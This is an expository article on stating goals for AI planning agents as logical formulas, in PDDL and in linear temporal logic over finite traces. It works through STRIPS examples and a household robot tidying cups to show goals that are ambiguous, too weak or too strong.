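# Stating goals for AI agents in logic, in plain language and in Lojban

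## What a goal statement has to do

A goal statement is the text or formula a person uses to give an agent its goal. An agent is a program or robot that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a robot that tidies a kitchen or a program that books travel. Engineers who work with planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, usually write the statement as a logical formula that is true when the job is done. Most other people would rather type or speak an ordinary sentence. A third option is to use a language such as Lojban, in which each sentence has only one grammatical reading. In any of these forms, the statement has to specify which outcomes count as success, in terms the agent can act on.

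Suppose a parent tells a household robot, "Put the cups in the cupboard and keep out of the nursery while the baby sleeps." Another adult would probably do this without asking questions, but the command is hard for a robot, and it contains most of the difficulties of writing goals.

### States, actions and plans

The basic vocabulary comes from automated planning, the branch of AI about choosing and organising actions. The textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2025) builds it from a set of states, a set of actions, and a function that gives the state resulting from each action. A state is one complete configuration of the things in the planner's model. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards. For example, a robot can put a cup in the cupboard only if the robot is in the kitchen and has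 the cup on its tray. Afterwards, the cup is in the cupboard and no longer on the tray. A plan is a finite sequence of actions.

Planners describe states with predicates, which are properties or relations that are true or false of named things. A predicate applied to particular things, such as `in(cup1, cupboard)`, is an atom, the smallest statement that can be true or false. In the classical notation, a state is the set of atoms that are true in it, and the planner treats every atom missing from the set as false. If nobody has recorded that a cup is in the nursery, the planner works as if it is not there.

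The goal is a formula too, and its meaning is a set of states. Ghallab and his co-authors write g for the goal formula, S for the set of all states, and S_g for the goal-states:

S_g = {s ∈ S | s ⊨ g}

S_g is the set of all states in which the goal g is true. A plan solves the problem if it leads from the starting state to any state in S_g. *Agent+P* (2025) uses the same definition for agents that operate software user interfaces.

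For example, a small model of the house might have three cups, each of which can be on the table, in the nursery, in the cupboard or on the robot's tray. The robot can be in the kitchen, the hall or the nursery, and the baby is asleep or awake. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 384 states. "All three cups are in the cupboard" is true in six of them, because the robot's position and the baby's sleep can still vary. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) likewise defines a goal as an equivalence set of world states, in which some variables do not matter and the agent may leave them at any value.

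The nursery does matter to the parent. Adding "the robot is not in the nursery with the baby asleep" to the formula removes one of the six states and leaves five. This does not capture what the parent asked, because a robot that rolls through the nursery at nap time, collects a cup and finishes in the kitchen still ends in one of the five. The prohibition applies to every state along the way, and a condition on the final state cannot express it.

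### From the wish to the act

A goal can go wrong in three places. The person's words may not match what they want, the agent may misinterpret those words, and the agent's actions may not match its interpretation.

The parent presumably wants a tidy kitchen and a baby who stays asleep. The command mentions a room but not noise, so a robot that clatters the cups against the nursery wall has still obeyed it. People often notice such omissions only when they see the agent's proposed plan. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats planning as a process that starts before the person has fully defined the goals. The user looks at a sample plan, then adds or drops goals and asks for another. In one example, a parent adds "never bring kids shopping", and a language model (a neural network trained on text) translates this into a formula meaning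 that no child is ever at the store.

An agent can also understand its goal perfectly and still not achieve it. The simplest procedure that Ghallab and his co-authors give for carrying out a plan observes the current state, performs the next action if its preconditions hold, and reports success once no actions remain. It reports failure only when the next action is impossible. If the last cup rolls off the shelf as the robot lets go, the procedure still reports success, because it never compares the final state with the goal. Adding one line to the procedure makes it check. The textbook advises such caution because the planner's model may not match the environment and unpredicted events can happen.

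These faults need different repairs. Rewording the command can make clear what "the cups" refers to, but it won't stop a cup from slipping, which may take a better gripper.

### The readings of the command

"The cups" could mean the cups on the kitchen table, which the parent may have been looking at while speaking. It could also mean every cup in the house, including the one somebody is drinking from and the one on the nursery shelf.

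"While the baby sleeps" can apply to only the second duty, in which case the robot puts the cups away whenever it can and stays out of the nursery during naps. It can also apply to both duties, in which case the robot must put the cups away during a nap and finish before the baby wakes.

The command also doesn't specify how long the cups must stay in the cupboard. On one reading, the robot is finished when the last cup goes in. On the other, it must keep the cups there, so if one is back on the table at four o'clock, the robot has to put it away again.

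With two options on each point, the sentence has eight readings. In many households they would lead to the same behaviour most of the time. A single cup in the nursery, with the baby asleep beside it, is enough to pull them apart:

| "The cups" are | "While the baby sleeps" limits | What the robot can do about the nursery cup |
|---|---|---|
| those on the kitchen table | either one duty or both | Leave it; it is not part of the job |
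| all those in the house | keeping out only | Wait until the baby wakes, then fetch it |
| all those in the house | both duties | Nothing, unless somebody else brings it out |

The last row is a true conflict because the robot can fulfil either duty alone but has no plan of its own that satisfies both. Fouilhé and her co-authors call such a group of goals a minimal unsolvable subset, meaning that no plan can meet them all together, although a plan exists for every smaller selection of them. In their test case, a parents' afternoon with shopping, dinner and a sports match, dinner and the match form such a subset because both fall in the evening. A minimal correction set is a smallest group of goals whose removal makes the rest possible; here, dropping either dinner or the match is enough. An algorithm can compute both kinds of set, but which goal to give up depends on the family's priorities,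 and the parent with the cups has not stated any. One can guess from knowing about babies that the baby's sleep matters more than the ninth cup, but the grammar of the command doesn't indicate this.

The word "keep" creates another problem, because the robot can violate the goal without moving. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, separates the actions an agent controls from those its environment performs, and here the baby falling asleep is an action of the environment. If the robot is permitted to be in the nursery when the baby falls asleep, a strict formula would count the goal as violated immediately, although the parent would surely accept a quick and quiet exit.

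### Kinds of goal

The command mixes several kinds of goal, and small changes to it would bring in others:

- Reach a state: every cup is in the cupboard, and then the job is over.
- Keep a state: the cups are in the cupboard from then on.
- Avoid a state: the robot is never in the nursery while the baby sleeps.
- Do things in an order: wash each cup before putting it away.
- Do as well as possible: finish with the fewest trips, or the least noise.

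Sifakis distinguishes transient goals, which an agent completes and sets aside, from invariant goals, which are constraints it must always respect. He argues that an agent needs both, because invariant goals alone don't produce progress and transient goals alone don't rule out bad outcomes. A robot with only the nursery rule could obey it by standing in the hall forever, and one with only the cup goal would take the shortest route, which passes the cot.

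A goal to keep a state is ambiguous. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) distinguishes reactive maintenance goals, where the agent restores the state after a violation, from proactive ones, where it acts beforehand to prevent a violation. The paper's example is a robot on Mars that refuels when its tank drops below a threshold. For the cups, a household wants a reactive goal, because a proactive robot might hold the cupboard door shut to stop people taking cups out. The nursery needs a proactive goal, because leaving promptly doesn't help once the robot has woken the baby.

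*Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu 2026) shows what can go wrong when a goal to avoid something is written as a goal to bring about its opposite. In Xu's example, a machine is meant to avoid being hurt. It has learned that pressing a button is usually followed by no hurt (a frequency of 0.9), and that pressing it while a light is on is often followed by hurt (0.7). If the designer writes "avoid hurt" as "bring about not-hurt", the machine can reason backwards from that goal to whatever usually precedes it, which gives it a reason to press the button. Since 0.9 exceeds 0.7, it may press even when the light is on. Xu's remedy is a separate kind of statement, the anti-goal, from which the machine derives reasons to refrain, though Xu tests it on only four very small cases. The paradox arises in Non-Axiomatic Logic, a system that passes degrees of desire backwards along its rules. A classical planner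 would not have this problem, because it takes no action to achieve a condition that is already true. The distinction between avoiding something and pursuing its opposite is still useful when writing goals, because "keep out of the nursery" is an instruction to refrain and should give a robot already in the kitchen no reason to move.

Unlike the other kinds of goal, doing as well as possible has no point at which it is achieved. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) notes that a preference can be used only to compare alternatives, not to determine when the agent has satisfied it. The planning textbook handles this by giving each action a cost. In one of its examples, three plans of one, three and four actions all reach the goal. If every action costs the same, only the one-action plan is optimal. Without costs, all three are equally good solutions. A parent who cares about noise therefore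 has to include noise in the cost or accept whichever plan the robot finds first.

### McCarthy's trip to the airport

The practice of giving a machine its goal as a logical formula is nearly as old as AI research. In *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper from a 1958 conference, McCarthy (1960) proposed the advice taker, a program that would draw conclusions from sentences in logic and act on some of those conclusions. McCarthy observed that programmers instruct machines mainly with sequences of commands, while people instruct one another mainly by describing the situation and adding a little about what they want. Commands run faster and assume no previous knowledge, but descriptions let the machine use what it already knows. The instructor can also add afterthoughts to a description, because its meaning depends less on the order of its sentences.

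His example is a man who sits at his desk at home, has his car at home too, and wishes to go to the airport. The predicate `at(x,y)` stands for "x is at y". The man's position is `at(I,desk)`, and the wish is:

`want(at(I,airport))`

This formula gives the desired state but no route to it. The route has to come from other premises, including the car's location, the fact that one can walk around the home and drive around the county, and a rule that a person who has gone to a place is at that place. A final rule is to do the first of two actions if carrying them out in order can bring about something wanted. The advice taker would derive `do(go(desk,car,walking))` from sixteen premises in eight steps, and the man would walk to his car. Only the wish and the man's present position are specific to this problem. McCarthy expected any machine that could find its way around as well as a person to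 have the other premises in memory, which is why the goal statement can be short.

In *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel said McCarthy's paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He asked why the man should walk to his car when a taxi might be cheaper or he might decide to cancel the flight. He also complained that the example ignored time, although the right action depends on when the man has to arrive and how fast his car goes. He objected to the predicate `at` as well, arguing that if it meant "near", chains of nearness would put everything near everything else. McCarthy answered that `at` was only a convenient label for the relation between a place and a smaller place within it, and that he had never meant to capture the English phrase. He conceded that practical problems would need a more complex model.

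McCarthy had the stronger argument about the predicate. A predicate's meaning depends on the rules and things that people connect with it, and the English word inside it is a reminder for human readers. The same holds for `in(cup1, cupboard)`, which could be true of a cup balanced on top of the cupboard if somebody had set up the robot's sensors that way. The objection about the taxi is harder to dismiss. A deadline is a missing fact that one can add to the premises, but the taxi is another way of reaching the same goal-state, and `want(at(I,airport))` doesn't rank one way above another. McCarthy's revision, *Axioms for the airport problem* (1983), ties the wish to a particular starting situation and includes a rule that an action "should" be done if it brings about what is wanted. He immediately added that the rule is open to objection, since it recommends any action that will achieve the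 goal. In the kitchen, it would recommend sweeping the cups off the table and into the cupboard with a broom, because `in(cup1, cupboard)` is true even if the cup is in pieces on the shelf.

### The choices that face a goal-writer

The person writing the robot's goal must first decide which states count as finished and which named objects and predicates will identify them. Planners usually take such goals in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. The nursery rule and any standing duty about the cups must be written as conditions on the whole sequence of events, which linear temporal logic (LTL) can express. A writer who prefers sentences can consider Lojban or a restricted form of English.

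Most people will write ordinary English and let software turn it into a plan, often with a language model as translator. They then need to know how often such translations are right and how to check one before the robot moves. For an agent that works on a computer, the writer can give an instruction, a test that the finished work must pass, or a check on the system's final state. A very capable agent may understand plain words better than its owner can write formulas, so the owner also has to ask whether a formal goal is still worth the trouble. The answers help in choosing which form to use for a given job.

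## Writing a goal-state as a logical predicate

To write a goal as a formula, the writer chooses the predicates, names the objects, joins the resulting atoms with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is", and then works out which states make the formula true. The last step is easy to skip, but it is the one that exposes mistakes.

### A first exercise with three blocks

Three toy blocks on a table make a good exercise because one can list every state. Suppose the table has room for all three, and a block can carry only one other block directly. Blocks A, B and C can stand separately (one arrangement), as a pair with the third block beside it (six), or as a single tower (six), for 13 arrangements in all. One predicate, `on(x,y)`, meaning that x rests directly on y, is enough to distinguish them.

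| Formula | Meaning | Arrangements, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| on(A,B) | A rests on B | 3 |
| on(A,B) ∧ on(B,C) | A rests on B and B on C | 1 |
| on(A,B) ∨ on(B,C) | at least one of the two holds | 5 |
| ¬on(A,B) | A does not rest on B | 10 |
| ∃x on(x,A) | there is a block on A | 6 |
| ∀x ¬on(x,A) | for all blocks, that block is not on A | 7 |

Three arrangements satisfy `on(A,B)`, with C beside the pair on the table, on top of A, or under B. Adding `on(B,C)` with "and" leaves only the last. Joining another atom with "and" can shrink the set of goal-states but never enlarge it, and "or" does the reverse.

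The choice of predicate matters as much as the connectives. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the first manual for the planning language of that name, defines `above` in terms of `on`: x is above y if x rests on y or on some block that is above y. `above(A,B)` is true in four arrangements, one more than `on(A,B)`, because it also allows the tower with C between A and B. Someone who writes `on(A,B)` but only wants A higher than B in the same tower excludes that arrangement needlessly.

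### The planning task and its unlisted facts

A goal formula has a definite meaning only inside a planning task. Fouilhé and colleagues define such a task as a list of five parts, τ = ⟨P, O, A, I, G⟩:

- P is a finite set of predicates, such as `in` and `broken`.
- O is a set of object names, such as `cup1` and `cupboard`.
- A is a set of action schemas, which are templates such as "put cup c away". Replacing c with the name of a cup gives an action the robot can perform.
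- I is the starting state, a set of atoms.
- G is the goal, also a set of atoms.

Each action a has a precondition pre(a), an add list add(a) and a delete list del(a). The planner may apply the action in state s if every atom of pre(a) is in s. The new state is then

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The planner removes the atoms on the delete list and then adds those on the add list. The goal is true once the state contains every atom of G, whatever other atoms it contains.

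The rule that unlisted atoms are false keeps descriptions short. With three cups and four places, there are twelve possible `in` atoms. A starting state lists the three true ones, and the other nine are false by default. The same rule makes careful delete lists necessary. If the action for putting a cup away adds `in(cup1, cupboard)` but fails to delete `in(cup1, tray)`, the cup is in two places at once in the model, and the goal is still true.

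Under this rule, a negative goal such as "Cup 1 is not broken" is true in the model whenever nobody has recorded a break, even if nobody has looked. A writer who needs assurance can use a positive predicate, such as `checked-whole(cup1)`, that only an inspection action can add. Ghallab and colleagues also gave PDDL an optional setting, `:open-world`, under which the planner doesn't have to treat an unknown fact as false.

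### How STRIPS tests a goal and works towards it

Add lists and delete lists come from STRIPS, a program that made plans for Shakey, the mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) described the state of the world as a set of logical formulas, which could include general rules as well as atoms. One of their rules was that an object in one place is not in a different place. STRIPS needed such rules because it accepted a statement as true only if it could prove it. It did not treat an unlisted fact as false, so to satisfy a goal containing "not", it had to prove the negative from its formulas.

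To test a goal, STRIPS added the goal's negation to the model and used a theorem prover to search for a contradiction, which would mean that the goal was already true. If the prover found none within a fixed amount of effort, STRIPS treated the unfinished proof as the difference between the present state and the goal. It then searched for an action whose add list would let the proof continue.

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, trace this procedure on a small errand. The robot is in room R1, door D1 connects R1 with R2, and BOX1 is in R2. The goal is to have some box in R1:

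`(∃x)[BOX(x) ∧ INROOM(x,R1)]`

The robot can go through a door (GOTHRU) or push an object through one (PUSHTHRU). The precondition of pushing is that the robot and the object are in the same room and that the door leads from there to the destination. Its delete list removes the old locations of both, and its add list puts both in the new room. STRIPS proceeds as follows:

1. It tries to prove the goal and fails. The proof could continue if the model contained `INROOM(BOX1,R1)`.
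2. PUSHTHRU can add that atom. STRIPS selects it, with BOX1 as the object and R1 as the destination, and takes its precondition as a subgoal.
3. This proof fails too, because the box is in R2 and the robot is not. GOTHRU can add `INROOM(ROBOT,R2)`, so its precondition becomes the next subgoal.
4. The robot is in R1 and D1 leads to R2, so STRIPS can prove this precondition from the starting model. It applies GOTHRU, deleting the robot's old location and adding the new one.
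5. The precondition for pushing now holds. STRIPS applies PUSHTHRU, which puts the robot and the box in R1, and then proves the original goal.

The robot's plan is to go through D1 and push BOX1 back through it. STRIPS chose the push first, although the robot performs it last, because the program picks actions by reasoning backwards from the goal and applies them forwards from the start.

Because of delete lists, the order of actions can matter even when the goal specifies no order. In one test, the goal was to have BOX1 next to BOX2 and BOX2 next to BOX3. Pushing a box deletes everything in the model about what is next to it. If the robot first pushed BOX3 against BOX2 and then pushed BOX2 to BOX1, the second push would delete the fact that BOX2 is next to BOX3. In the plan that Fikes and Nilsson report, the robot moves BOX2 to BOX1 and then BOX3 to BOX2.

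Anything an action's lists leave out stays as it was. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), an earlier technical note with the same title, explains why. A previous system, by Cordell Green, needed a separate axiom for each relation that an action did not affect, such as one saying that objects stay put while the robot moves. Repeatedly proving that unaffected relations still held was tedious, so STRIPS assumed they did. That assumption also limits what a goal can protect. If no action has `broken` on its add list, an intact cup stays intact in the model however roughly the robot handles it, and adding "no cup is broken" to the goal will not change the plan.

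### The cup goal in PDDL

A committee wrote PDDL for a 1998 planning competition so that different planners could attempt the same problems. Ghallab and colleagues meant it to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning what predicates and actions there are and what the actions do, without advice on how to reach a goal. A task usually takes two files. The domain file for the kitchen could begin like this:

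```
(define (domain tidy-kitchen)
  (:requirements :adl)
  (:types cup place)
  (:constants kitchen hall nursery
              table cupboard tray - place)
  (:predicates (in ?c - cup ?p - place)
               (robot-in ?p - place)
               (broken ?c - cup))
  (:action put-away
    :parameters (?c - cup)
    :precondition (and (robot-in kitchen) (in ?c tray))
    :effect (and (in ?c cupboard) (not (in ?c tray))))
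  ; actions for driving and for loading the tray go here
)
```

Names with a question mark are variables, and the word after a hyphen gives a type. PDDL has no separate delete list; the line `(not (in ?c tray))` among the effects does that work. The problem file contains the objects, the starting state and the goal:

```
(define (problem after-breakfast)
  (:domain tidy-kitchen)
  (:objects cup1 cup2 cup3 - cup)
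  (:init (robot-in kitchen)
         (in cup1 table) (in cup2 table)
         (in cup3 nursery))
  (:goal (forall (?c - cup) (in ?c cupboard))))
```

The goal line reads "for every cup c, c is in the cupboard". "Every" covers only the cups declared under `:objects`, so the goal can be true even if an undeclared fourth cup is in the dishwasher. The file also has no line stating that the cups are whole, because leaving out `broken` makes it false for each cup.

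The tutorial *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* distinguishes static predicates, which no action changes, from dynamic ones. This distinction allows a quick check on any goal, because an atom with a static predicate is either true from the start or impossible to achieve.

PDDL's grammar for goals includes `and`, `or`, `not`, `imply`, `exists` and `forall`, but a planner may not accept them all. According to the tutorial, most planners support little more than the STRIPS subset, and some that claim to support the larger subset, ADL, still reject quantifiers in goals. It advises using the simplest constructs that will do. For three cups, that means writing the goal out:

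```
(:goal (and (in cup1 cupboard)
            (in cup2 cupboard)
            (in cup3 cupboard)))
```

In this problem the two versions have the same goal-states. If somebody adds `cup4` to the list of objects, the goal-states will differ, because only the version with `forall` covers the new cup.

"Some cup is in the cupboard" is harder to express for a planner that accepts only atoms joined by "and". One solution is to invent an atom `done`, make it the whole goal, and add an action that has "this cup is in the cupboard" as its precondition and `done` as its effect. *PDDL Generators* (Seipp, Torralba and Hoffmann), a collection of programs that produce benchmark problems, documents a competition domain called Pathways that uses this method. The atoms in its goal field are dummies, and the real goals are in the preconditions of extra actions. Anyone who checks such a task must also read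 the domain file, because the goal line alone doesn't show which states are wanted.

### Goals that are too weak or too strong

Leaving aside the robot's position and the baby's sleep, three cups in four places (table, nursery, cupboard and tray) have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 placements. Small changes of wording give very different goals:

| Goal | Placements, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Every cup is in the cupboard | 1 |
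| Some cup is in the cupboard | 37 |
| There is one place where all the cups are | 4 |
| For every cup, there is a place where it is | 64 |

Subtracting the 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 placements in which all the cups are elsewhere leaves 37. The last two goals differ only in the order of "there is" and "for every". The first goal of the two requires the cups to be in the same place, and the second is already true before the robot acts.

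Now suppose that each cup can also be whole or broken. Each placement then has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of whole and broken cups, so the model has 512 states. "Every cup is in the cupboard" is true in eight of them. The parent had in mind the one in which all the cups are whole, but the other seven each contain at least one broken cup.

A goal is too weak if it admits states that the person would reject, and too strong if it excludes states that the person would accept. The cup goal is too weak. But a planner does not pick a goal-state at random, so the chance of a breakage is not seven in eight. If breaking a cup takes an extra action, a planner that looks for short plans will leave it out. If the robot can sweep the cups in with a broom, the shortest plan may well be to do that, even if some break. The harm a weak goal does therefore depends on the actions available.

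Adding "and no cup is broken" cuts the eight states to one. It also makes the goal too strong if cup 2 is already broken. No action in the model mends cups, so no plan exists, even though the parent would still be glad to have the other two put away.

One way to repair the goal is to require that every cup that was whole at the start is now whole and in the cupboard. This is safer than "every cup that is not broken is in the cupboard", which tests whether a cup is broken only at the end, after the robot has had a chance to break it. That goal allows each cup to be either whole and in the cupboard or broken and in any of four places. This gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 states, and in 64 of them all three cups are broken. A robot with a hammer could therefore achieve it by breaking cups 1 and 3, without carrying anything. Stating the safer goal in PDDL takes one more static predicate, `whole-at-start`,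 which the starting state lists for cups 1 and 3.

The 1998 version of PDDL could also do this with safety constraints, which were background goals that the writer stated once for a whole domain. A plan could not end with a new violation, but the agent did not have to repair earlier ones. "No cup is broken" as a safety constraint would forbid further breakages but allow a cup that was already broken. Ghallab and colleagues give the example of a software agent that must not delete files without a backup on tape. According to *PDDL papers*, a list of the language's definitions from the automated planning conference ICAPS, the version for the 2000 competition omitted safety constraints and other features that the previous contest had not used.

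Goals often leave out facts that are already true, because nobody thinks of them as something to achieve. The PDDL manual includes a well-known example by Edwin Pednault. A briefcase, a dictionary and a paycheck are at home, with the paycheck inside the briefcase. The owner wants the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home:

`(:goal (and (at B office) (at D office) (at P home)))`

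The last atom is true at the start, but without it in the goal, the planner could put the dictionary in the briefcase and move the briefcase with the paycheck still inside, since moving the briefcase moves everything in it. With the atom in the goal, the plan has to include taking the paycheck out. To find such omissions, a writer can ask of each action's effects in the domain file whether it would matter if they remained at the end. This check covers only effects in the model, which may leave out others, such as noise.

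People often notice when a goal is too strong, because the planner finds no plan or a needlessly long one. A goal that is too weak is harder to notice. The resulting plan passes every formal test, so the writer has to look for the fault.

### Goals that people have given to planners

Shakey's builders and the organisers of planning competitions recorded many goals. Shakey also took commands in English, which other software translated into formulas like those below. The competition goals in this table follow the descriptions that Seipp and colleagues collected, except the Rovers goal, which follows Long's *The Rovers Domain* (2003).

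| Task | Goal | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakey: change rooms | INROOM(ROBOT,R2) | The robot's room | Its position in the room |
| Shakey: fetch a box | (∃x)[BOX(x) ∧ INROOM(x,R1)] | At least one box is in R1 | Which box, and where in R1 |
| Shakey: group the boxes | NEXTTO(BOX1,BOX2) ∧ NEXTTO(BOX2,BOX3) | Two pairs of neighbours | Where the group stands, and whether boxes 1 and 3 touch |
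| Shakey: turn on the light | STATUS(LIGHTSWITCH1,ON) | The switch | Where the robot and the boxes end up |
| Blocksworld | A list of "on" atoms | Which blocks rest on which | The position of any block without an atom of its own |
| Parking | A second configuration of the same cars | The arrangement of the cars | The moves that produce it |
| Rovers | Data from the chosen sites, sent to the lander | Which data arrive | Which rover sends them, and where the rovers stop |
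| Tidybot | Household objects at places in cupboards | The objects' places | Where the robots and their carts finish |

The light switch was high on a wall, so the robot had to stand on a box to reach it. STRIPS found a six-action plan in which the robot walks to BOX1, climbs onto it, climbs off, pushes it to the switch, climbs back on and turns on the light. The first climb achieves nothing, but the plan is correct because the goal concerns only the switch. Fikes and Nilsson attributed the extra steps to their search method, which tended to pursue one line of actions deeply before trying others. The real Shakey could neither climb boxes nor turn on switches, so the plan existed only in the model.

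Fikes and Nilsson also stated the goal of gathering three boxes as "there is a place x such that BOX1, BOX2 and BOX3 are all at x". This lets the planner choose the meeting place. STRIPS chose the place where BOX1 already stood, which saved a push. Read literally, the formula puts all three boxes on one spot, and Fikes and Nilsson called the version that puts the boxes next to one another more realistic.

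The goals in the competitions' Blocksworld problems can be true in more than one arrangement of the blocks, even though each goal is made from a single arrangement. The generator draws two random arrangements, uses one as the start, and keeps only the "on" atoms between blocks from the other as the goal. With three blocks, if the second arrangement has A on B and C beside them, the goal is `on(A,B)`, which is true in three arrangements. If the second arrangement has all the blocks on the table, the goal has no atoms and any arrangement satisfies it. Only a single tower produces a goal with one goal-state.

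Parking is close to the opposite extreme. A street has N places at the curb, each with room for a second car double-parked, and the problems contain 2(N − 1) cars. With seven places, there are twelve cars and one free place to manoeuvre in. The goal leaves little choice about the final arrangement, so the difficulty is in ordering the moves.

Two workshop domains show how a goal depends on the agent's abilities and materials. In Schedule, machines shape, paint, polish and drill parts. The goal for a part may include a colour, a hole or a surface finish, and any property it doesn't mention is free. Goals never require any shape but cylindrical, because the machines can't make any other. In Woodworking, the generator sets the number of parts, from 3 to 30, separately from the supply of wood, for which it uses factors of 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0. The parts belong to the goal and the wood to the starting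 state, so someone who reads only the goal can't tell how much wood the workshop can waste.

The problems in Rovers grew from one rover and three goals to fourteen rovers and 69 goals. The basic version does not score plans on fuel or time. Long describes variants in which planners also had to minimise the number of recharges or the total duration, and *The (Extended) Rovers Domain* adds preferences about the route. Unlike `in(cup1, cupboard)`, the goal atoms in Rovers record a past event. Once the lander has received the data, they stay true wherever the rover goes next. When a goal requires that something has happened, a writer can likewise have an action add an atom that no other action deletes. "Wash each cup" becomes `washed(cup1)`, though the atom does not show whether the cup was washed before or after it went into the cupboard.

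## Goals about order, upkeep and prohibition

The nursery rule concerns what happens on the way to the final state. Suppose somebody records the state of the house every ten minutes, five times in all. The baby sleeps through steps 1 to 3. One cup is in the nursery, and the robot fetches it either early, at step 3, or late, at step 4:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | asleep | asleep | asleep | awake | awake |
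| Robot, early trace | kitchen | kitchen | nursery | hall | kitchen |
| Robot, late trace | kitchen | kitchen | hall | nursery | kitchen |
| All cups in the cupboard | no | no | no | no | yes |

A trace is the sequence of states the world passes through while the agent acts. Only the early trace breaks the rule, but both traces end in the same state, with the baby awake, the robot in the kitchen and the cups put away. A formula about the final state is therefore true for both traces or false for both.

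The writer could store the past in the state, as `washed(cup1)` does, by adding an atom `disturbed` that becomes true when the robot is in the nursery during a nap and never becomes false again. Every action that could break the rule would then need an extra effect to set `disturbed`, and so would the event of the baby falling asleep. It is usually easier to write a formula about the whole trace.

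### Linear temporal logic

LTL adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for specifying concurrent programs, and its traces are infinite, which suits a program that should never stop. A robot's errand does stop. For such cases there is a version for finite traces, LTLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define as follows, in slightly different symbols:

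| Formula | Name | True at step i if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | there is a step i + 1, and φ is true there |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at step i or at some later step |
| G φ | always | φ is true at step i and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some step j, which is i or later, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j |

A formula is true of a trace if it is true at the first step. "Until" requires its second condition to be true at some step. "The robot is in the hall until the baby wakes" is false if the baby is still asleep when the trace ends, even if the robot never left the hall. "Weak until" does not have this requirement.

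With `tidy` for "all the cups are in the cupboard", the command is easy to write if "while the baby sleeps" limits only the duty to keep out:

`F tidy ∧ G(asleep → ¬nursery)`

If the phrase limits both duties, the formula also has to tie the work to the nap. Let `carrying` mean that the robot has a cup on its tray:

`F(asleep ∧ tidy) ∧ G(carrying → asleep) ∧ G(asleep → ¬nursery)`

Without the middle part, a robot could put the cups away in the morning and satisfy the formula when the baby fell asleep after lunch. In both traces, the nursery cup is on the robot's tray at step 4, so the parts come out like this:

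| Part of the formula | Early trace | Late trace |
|---|---|---|
| F tidy | true, from step 5 | true, from step 5 |
| G(asleep → ¬nursery) | false, because of step 3 | true |
| F(asleep ∧ tidy) | false | false |
| G(carrying → asleep) | false, because of step 4 | false, because of step 4 |

An "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the robot may be anywhere at steps 4 and 5. The late trace therefore satisfies the command if the phrase applies only to the duty to keep out, but neither trace satisfies it if the phrase applies to both duties.

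To give a robot that is in the nursery when the baby falls asleep one step to leave, the writer can use weak next, N φ, which means "if there is a next step, φ is true there":

`G(asleep → N(asleep → ¬nursery))`

If the baby is asleep at one step and still asleep at the next, the robot must be out by the second step. Ordinary next (X) would make the formula fail whenever the baby was asleep at the last step of a trace, because X φ is false there for any φ.

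Some standard formulas also change meaning when the trace is finite. On an infinite trace, `GF tidy` means that the cups keep returning to the cupboard forever, and `FG tidy` means that from some point on they stay there. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, both mean only that the cups are in the cupboard at the last step. Copying either formula from a text about infinite traces therefore gives an ordinary final-state goal.

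LTLf also cannot express some regular patterns, such as two conditions that alternate throughout the trace. De Giacomo and Vardi propose an extension, LDLf, that can express them and belongs to the same complexity class.

### Turning a formula into an automaton

Software can follow such a goal with a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a device with a finite number of internal states that reads the trace one step at a time. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) gives the property that makes this useful: for every LTLf formula there is a DFA that accepts exactly the traces of which the formula is true. For `F tidy ∧ G(asleep → ¬nursery)`, three internal states are enough:

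| Present state | Robot in the nursery, baby asleep | Otherwise, cups all away | Otherwise, cups not all away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Failed | Done | Waiting |
| Done (accepting) | Failed | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

On the late trace, the automaton stays in Waiting for four steps and then moves to Done. On the early trace, it moves to Failed at step 3 and cannot leave. The automaton can leave Done, because the robot can still break the nursery rule during the next nap.

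A planner can search through pairs of a house state and an automaton state. The small house has 384 states and the automaton has 3, so there are at most 384 × 3 = 1,152 pairs. The goal is then again a condition on the final state, that the automaton is in Done. The automaton's state provides the record that the writer would otherwise have had to build by hand with `disturbed`.

Converting a formula to a DFA can require a very large number of states. De Giacomo and Vardi first build an alternating automaton, whose internal states are essentially parts of the formula, so its size grows in proportion to the formula's. They then convert it to a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states, and finally to a DFA. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) states that the size of the nondeterministic automaton is exponential in the length of the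 formula, and that of the DFA is doubly exponential. If the bounds were exactly 2ⁿ and 2 to the power 2ⁿ, a formula of length 5 could need 32 states in the nondeterministic automaton and about 4.3 billion in the DFA. These are worst cases, and a household goal can need far fewer states, as the kitchen formula does.

Deciding whether any trace can satisfy an LTLf formula is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponential time on the hardest cases. De Giacomo and Vardi prove this using STRIPS planning, which is also PSPACE-complete. They write the starting state, the preconditions and effects of every action, and the goal as one formula, which some trace satisfies exactly when a plan exists. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that limiting the length of the trace makes the problem NP-complete. This is still hard in the worst case, but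 a proposed trace is then quick to check.

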